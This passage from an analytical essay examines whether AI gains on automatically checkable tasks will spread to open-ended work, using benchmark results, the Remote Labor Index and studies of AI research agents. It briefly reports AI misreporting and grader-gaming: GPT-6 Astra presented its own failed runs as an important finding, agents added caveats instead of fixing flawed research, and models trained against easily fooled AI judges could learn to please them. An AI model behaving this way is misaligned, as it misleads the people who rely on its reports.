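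If Patel is wrong about this, the estimates of r could be misleading. They come from periods when the same people found both small and large ideas, and automation might speed up only the search for small ones. Suppose a large idea arrives every seven years, as the count since AlexNet suggests, and small refinements can then multiply its efficiency by 1,000 before they run out. At 3x a year, the refinements last a little over six years, almost until the next large idea. If AI makes progress on refinements ten times as fast, they run out after about eight months. Progress then stalls for more than six years, and the long-run pace is still 1,000x every seven years. If AI also doubled the rate at which large ideas arrived, the long-run pace would be 1,000x every three and a half years.

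However, the burst of progress could matter more than the wait for the next large idea. A 1,000x gain in effective compute over eight months might be enough to reach transformative AI with existing methods. It might also produce AI systems good enough to find that idea themselves.

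## Whether gains on checkable tasks lead to transformative capability

Faster AI research would matter much less if it improved the wrong skills. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code, and developers train models on the same kinds of tasks. Programs can't check much of the other work a transformation would depend on, such as designing products, managing people or deciding what to research. AI could therefore continue its past trend on every benchmark without becoming transformative.

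### Why checkable tasks improve fastest

Reinforcement learning requires grading every attempt at a task. Suppose a developer has 100,000 tasks and wants ten attempts at each. If the tasks are mathematics problems, a program can grade all one million answers for almost nothing. If an expert paid $100 an hour needed an hour to grade each attempt, the grading would cost $100 million, and the developer would have to repeat much of it for the next model. If the task were to devise a business strategy, it might take years to find out whether the strategy worked.

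In the *Grant Sanderson* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says there is no fundamental difference between a benchmark and a training environment. Both need tasks and a way of scoring them, so a skill that nobody can benchmark is also hard to train.

AI systems could do the marking instead, but they are easy to fool. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to use an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects such as floor plans, ring designs and animated advertisements. Usually, people compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center tuned its judge on older models until it accepted about 3 percent of their work, roughly as people did. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 percent for people, and 18.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's,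 compared with 8.3 percent for people.

To judge a design properly, an agent has to open it in professional software, which agents still do badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. The agent judging the designs ranked the models almost correctly, and training mainly requires telling better attempts from worse ones. But a model trained against such a judge would probably learn to make more attractive pictures of bad designs.

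A few weak skills can hold back a whole project. Suppose a project has ten steps that all have to go right. Developers can train AI on eight of them with automatic marking, and AI gets each of the other two right half the time. If its success rate on each of the eight rises from 90 to 99 percent, its chance of completing the project rises from 11 to 23 percent. Perfecting those eight steps would add only two points. Raising the success rate on each of the other two from 50 to 80 percent instead would take the chance from 23 to 59 percent.

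### Tests on real work

Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap by giving AI its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes Anson Ho's first attempt, in which AI agents failed every task. In October 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 23). Graders applied the same requirements they would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100 percent meant that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65 percent.

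*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, again with six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index misses something that matters in this work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

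In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program could confirm that the experiment had run, but someone had to notice that the result was meaningless.

No model passed any task, but that result makes progress look slower than it is. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65 percent of the time, it meets all ten about 1 percent of the time. At 82 percent, the chance is 14 percent, and at 95 percent it is 60 percent. Real requirements aren't independent, but AI can still improve a lot before it completes any task to standard. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first try, and a test that drops the tasks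 AI has mastered will keep showing failures on the rest.

The Remote Labor Index covers many more kinds of work. When it came out, the best agent matched the professional on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5 percent). Less than a year later, Fable 5 did so on 38 (15.8 percent). Some of that gain came from better tools around the models, including a separate AI critic that sends work back for revision. Another rise of the same size in log-odds would bring the rate to 58 percent, and one more would bring it to 91 percent.

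The Center for AI Safety also found that an AI's success rate on these projects does not fall as the projects take people longer. Current models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finish some long ones in minutes. METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software, are therefore a poor guide to how long a task AI can handle in other fields.

### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested research judgment more directly. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers, having spent months on the same questions, reviewed the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a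 table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on.

For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running AI models, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. But the agents had done nearly all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Their initial hypotheses were reasonable and resembled those the human researchers had started with.

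The agents did badly after those hypotheses ran into trouble. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other dropped six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, then wrote a paper arguing that the approach couldn't work. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human reviewers later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, and left more than half their AI budgets unspent.

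Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. The model made many of the same mistakes, though it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They tried to limit the effect of their views by releasing the reviews and asking 12 collaborators for predictions beforehand. The median prediction was a 30 percent chance of at least a weak acceptance, and nine of 11 respondents wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The results are good evidence that engineering skill was ahead of research judgment in mid-2026, but they can't show how long that gap will last,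 and stronger models have come out since.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. All three authors also worked on the Kirgis study, so the paper doesn't independently confirm that study's findings. A single round of failures can't show that a gap is growing, but benchmark trends offer some support. In log-odds, scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose roughly two to three times as fast as scores on the Remote Labor Index, so the gap grew by that measure, even though AI was also improving quickly at freelance work.

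### Proving theorems and choosing questions

The same gap may exist within mathematics, where AI has made its most impressive progress. Ord points out in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation. Computers took that over, and software later automated much of the rearranging of formulas. AI is now automating proof, but Ord thinks that asking the right questions and opening new fields are deeper work, and he sees very little evidence that AI can do either.

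He uses information theory to show how much of the work can lie in choosing the question. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the theorem except the answer, which is one bit. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the question supplies 199 of them. There are 2^200 possible statements of that length, so a machine that settled one every microsecond would need about 5 × 10^46 years to settle them all.

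Language models don't search through every possible question, the approach this argument rules out. A model trained on mathematics papers already gives most of these questions a negligible probability, just as it rarely writes random strings of letters. It is harder to tell an important question from one that merely sounds like mathematics. Ord allows that models might have picked up this skill from pretraining or from learning to prove things, but he doubts it because developers have no good benchmark or reward for it. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away.

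The history of group theory shows why such a reward is hard to design. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois soon approached the same problem through symmetry, which led to group theory, now important in physics and cryptography. The academy rejected Galois's papers, which were also incomplete and unclear. A proof checker would give two correct proofs the same mark, even if only one of them opened a new field. Patel told Sanderson that it might take a hundred years to verify that a concept like group theory was worth having.

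### Whether narrow gains spread

Transformers and reasoning models are the best precedents for expecting gains on checkable tasks to spread, because researchers first tuned transformers on translation and reasoning models on school mathematics. But a method might spread to a new field only once developers train a model on that field's data, or a model trained in one field might become more capable in others without further training there.

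The Transformer was developed for language but also worked for images, because developers had vast numbers of images to train on. It is a weak precedent for open-ended work if what developers lack there is a reliable way to judge results. Reasoning models are a better precedent, because learning to check a step and try another approach can help with many problems. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores also suggests that some skills carry over, though developers may have trained on similar projects.

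Gains on checkable tasks have still transferred unevenly to other work. About three years before their 2026 conversation, Patel asked Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson correctly predicted that winning gold would be just one more benchmark. Even among checkable tasks, strength in one field doesn't guarantee strength in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

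Patel accepts that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. His case for broad progress depends on AI becoming very good at AI research. He argues that such an AI can invent better ways of learning, and that models that learn better will improve at everything else, so video editing wouldn't need its own benchmark. He adds that machine learning researchers can improve pretraining data without being experts in other subjects.

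Cindy Wu objects that choosing a good target is most of the work, which challenges the most important step of this plan. Pretraining loss is a good target, but reinforcement learning hardly affects it. Patel also suggests testing whether an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Success would be remarkable, but the test is a single problem with a famous answer, and there is far less text from that period to train on. His suggestion to measure how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game is more practical, because a program can keep score and developers can make new games. But an AI could learn new games quickly and still judge a six-month project badly.

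The agents in the Kirgis study also had a target: to produce a paper that reviewers would accept. AI reviewers gave them feedback, but the agents made their claims safer without making the research better. This supports Wu, because a correct target can still give an agent little help in reaching it.

However, the field may not need new targets often. Choosing next-token prediction as a target was a major insight, and researchers have since spent years lowering the loss on it. If people choose a good target every few years and AI systems do most of the optimization, progress could be very fast between those choices. The objection is therefore stronger against a fully automated loop than against continued progress that involves people.

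### More of the same or a new idea

AI's remaining weaknesses differ in how easily developers could train them away. The table gives a rough judgment for each.

| Ability | What developers would need | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to budgets, deadlines and instructions for days | Long tasks with limits that a program can check | More of the same |
| Using professional design software | Practice and better AI judges | More of the same |
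| Good taste in graphics and writing | Verdicts from many skilled people | More of the same, at high cost |
| Knowing when to abandon a research approach | Many long projects with reliable verdicts | Unclear |
| Lasting learning on the job | A way to keep learning after release | Perhaps a new idea |
| Opening new fields of research | Verdicts that may take decades | Probably a new idea |

The budget problem looks the easiest to fix. Opus 4.8 spent too little and GPT-5.6 Sol spent too fast, and a program can measure both mistakes. Training models in research judgment would be expensive but perhaps possible. Ten thousand runs at $3,000 each would cost $30 million, which a leading company can afford, but finding experts to spend days reviewing each paper would be much harder. AI reviewers might replace the experts if they can recognize good research. The Kirgis study doesn't show whether they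 can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

Learning on the job is the most likely example of an ability that models lack and that more training won't supply. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but didn't improve. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling with the video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. The games were different, but the results fit a pattern in which models improve from one release to the next while learning little from their own experience.

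Training models to improve with experience might not require a new idea, just reinforcement learning on longer tasks. A program can measure how much a model improves over, say, 30 games, so developers could reward models for taking useful notes and applying them. But notes may not be enough for skills that people acquire through practice and can't easily describe. Models might then have to keep adjusting their parameters after release, and developers would need to prevent what a model learns from one job from damaging its other skills.

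### Limits from adoption

Slow economic change is weak evidence that AI lacks ability, because organizations can also be slow to use a capable technology. The Remote Labor Index helps separate these explanations, since evaluators judge the finished work and no client has to reorganize a business. Fable 5 failed to match the professional on 84 percent of projects because it lacked the capability. Kapoor and colleagues use self-driving cars as an example of slow adoption, since the cars face resistance even though they are safer than human drivers.

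Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organizations change. *AI as Normal Technology*, their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Their position is therefore compatible with very large effects and does not predict a plateau.

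Medicine shows how much adoption can matter. Suppose discovering a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. An AI that discovered drugs instantly would shorten the wait for a new drug only from 12 years to eight. Kapoor and colleagues treat this as a reason to look for faster and safer ways to test drugs. People who expect superintelligence to remove these obstacles would reply that a capable enough AI could find those ways itself. Regulators and patients would still need to accept them.

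Adoption can be quick where few people have to agree. Epoch AI partly automated its basic charts once a model could make them reliably, and AI companies can use new models in their own research before anyone else has them. AI could therefore become capable enough to transform society years before most of society changes. Slow adoption could also hold back capability, because AI companies need revenue to keep buying chips.
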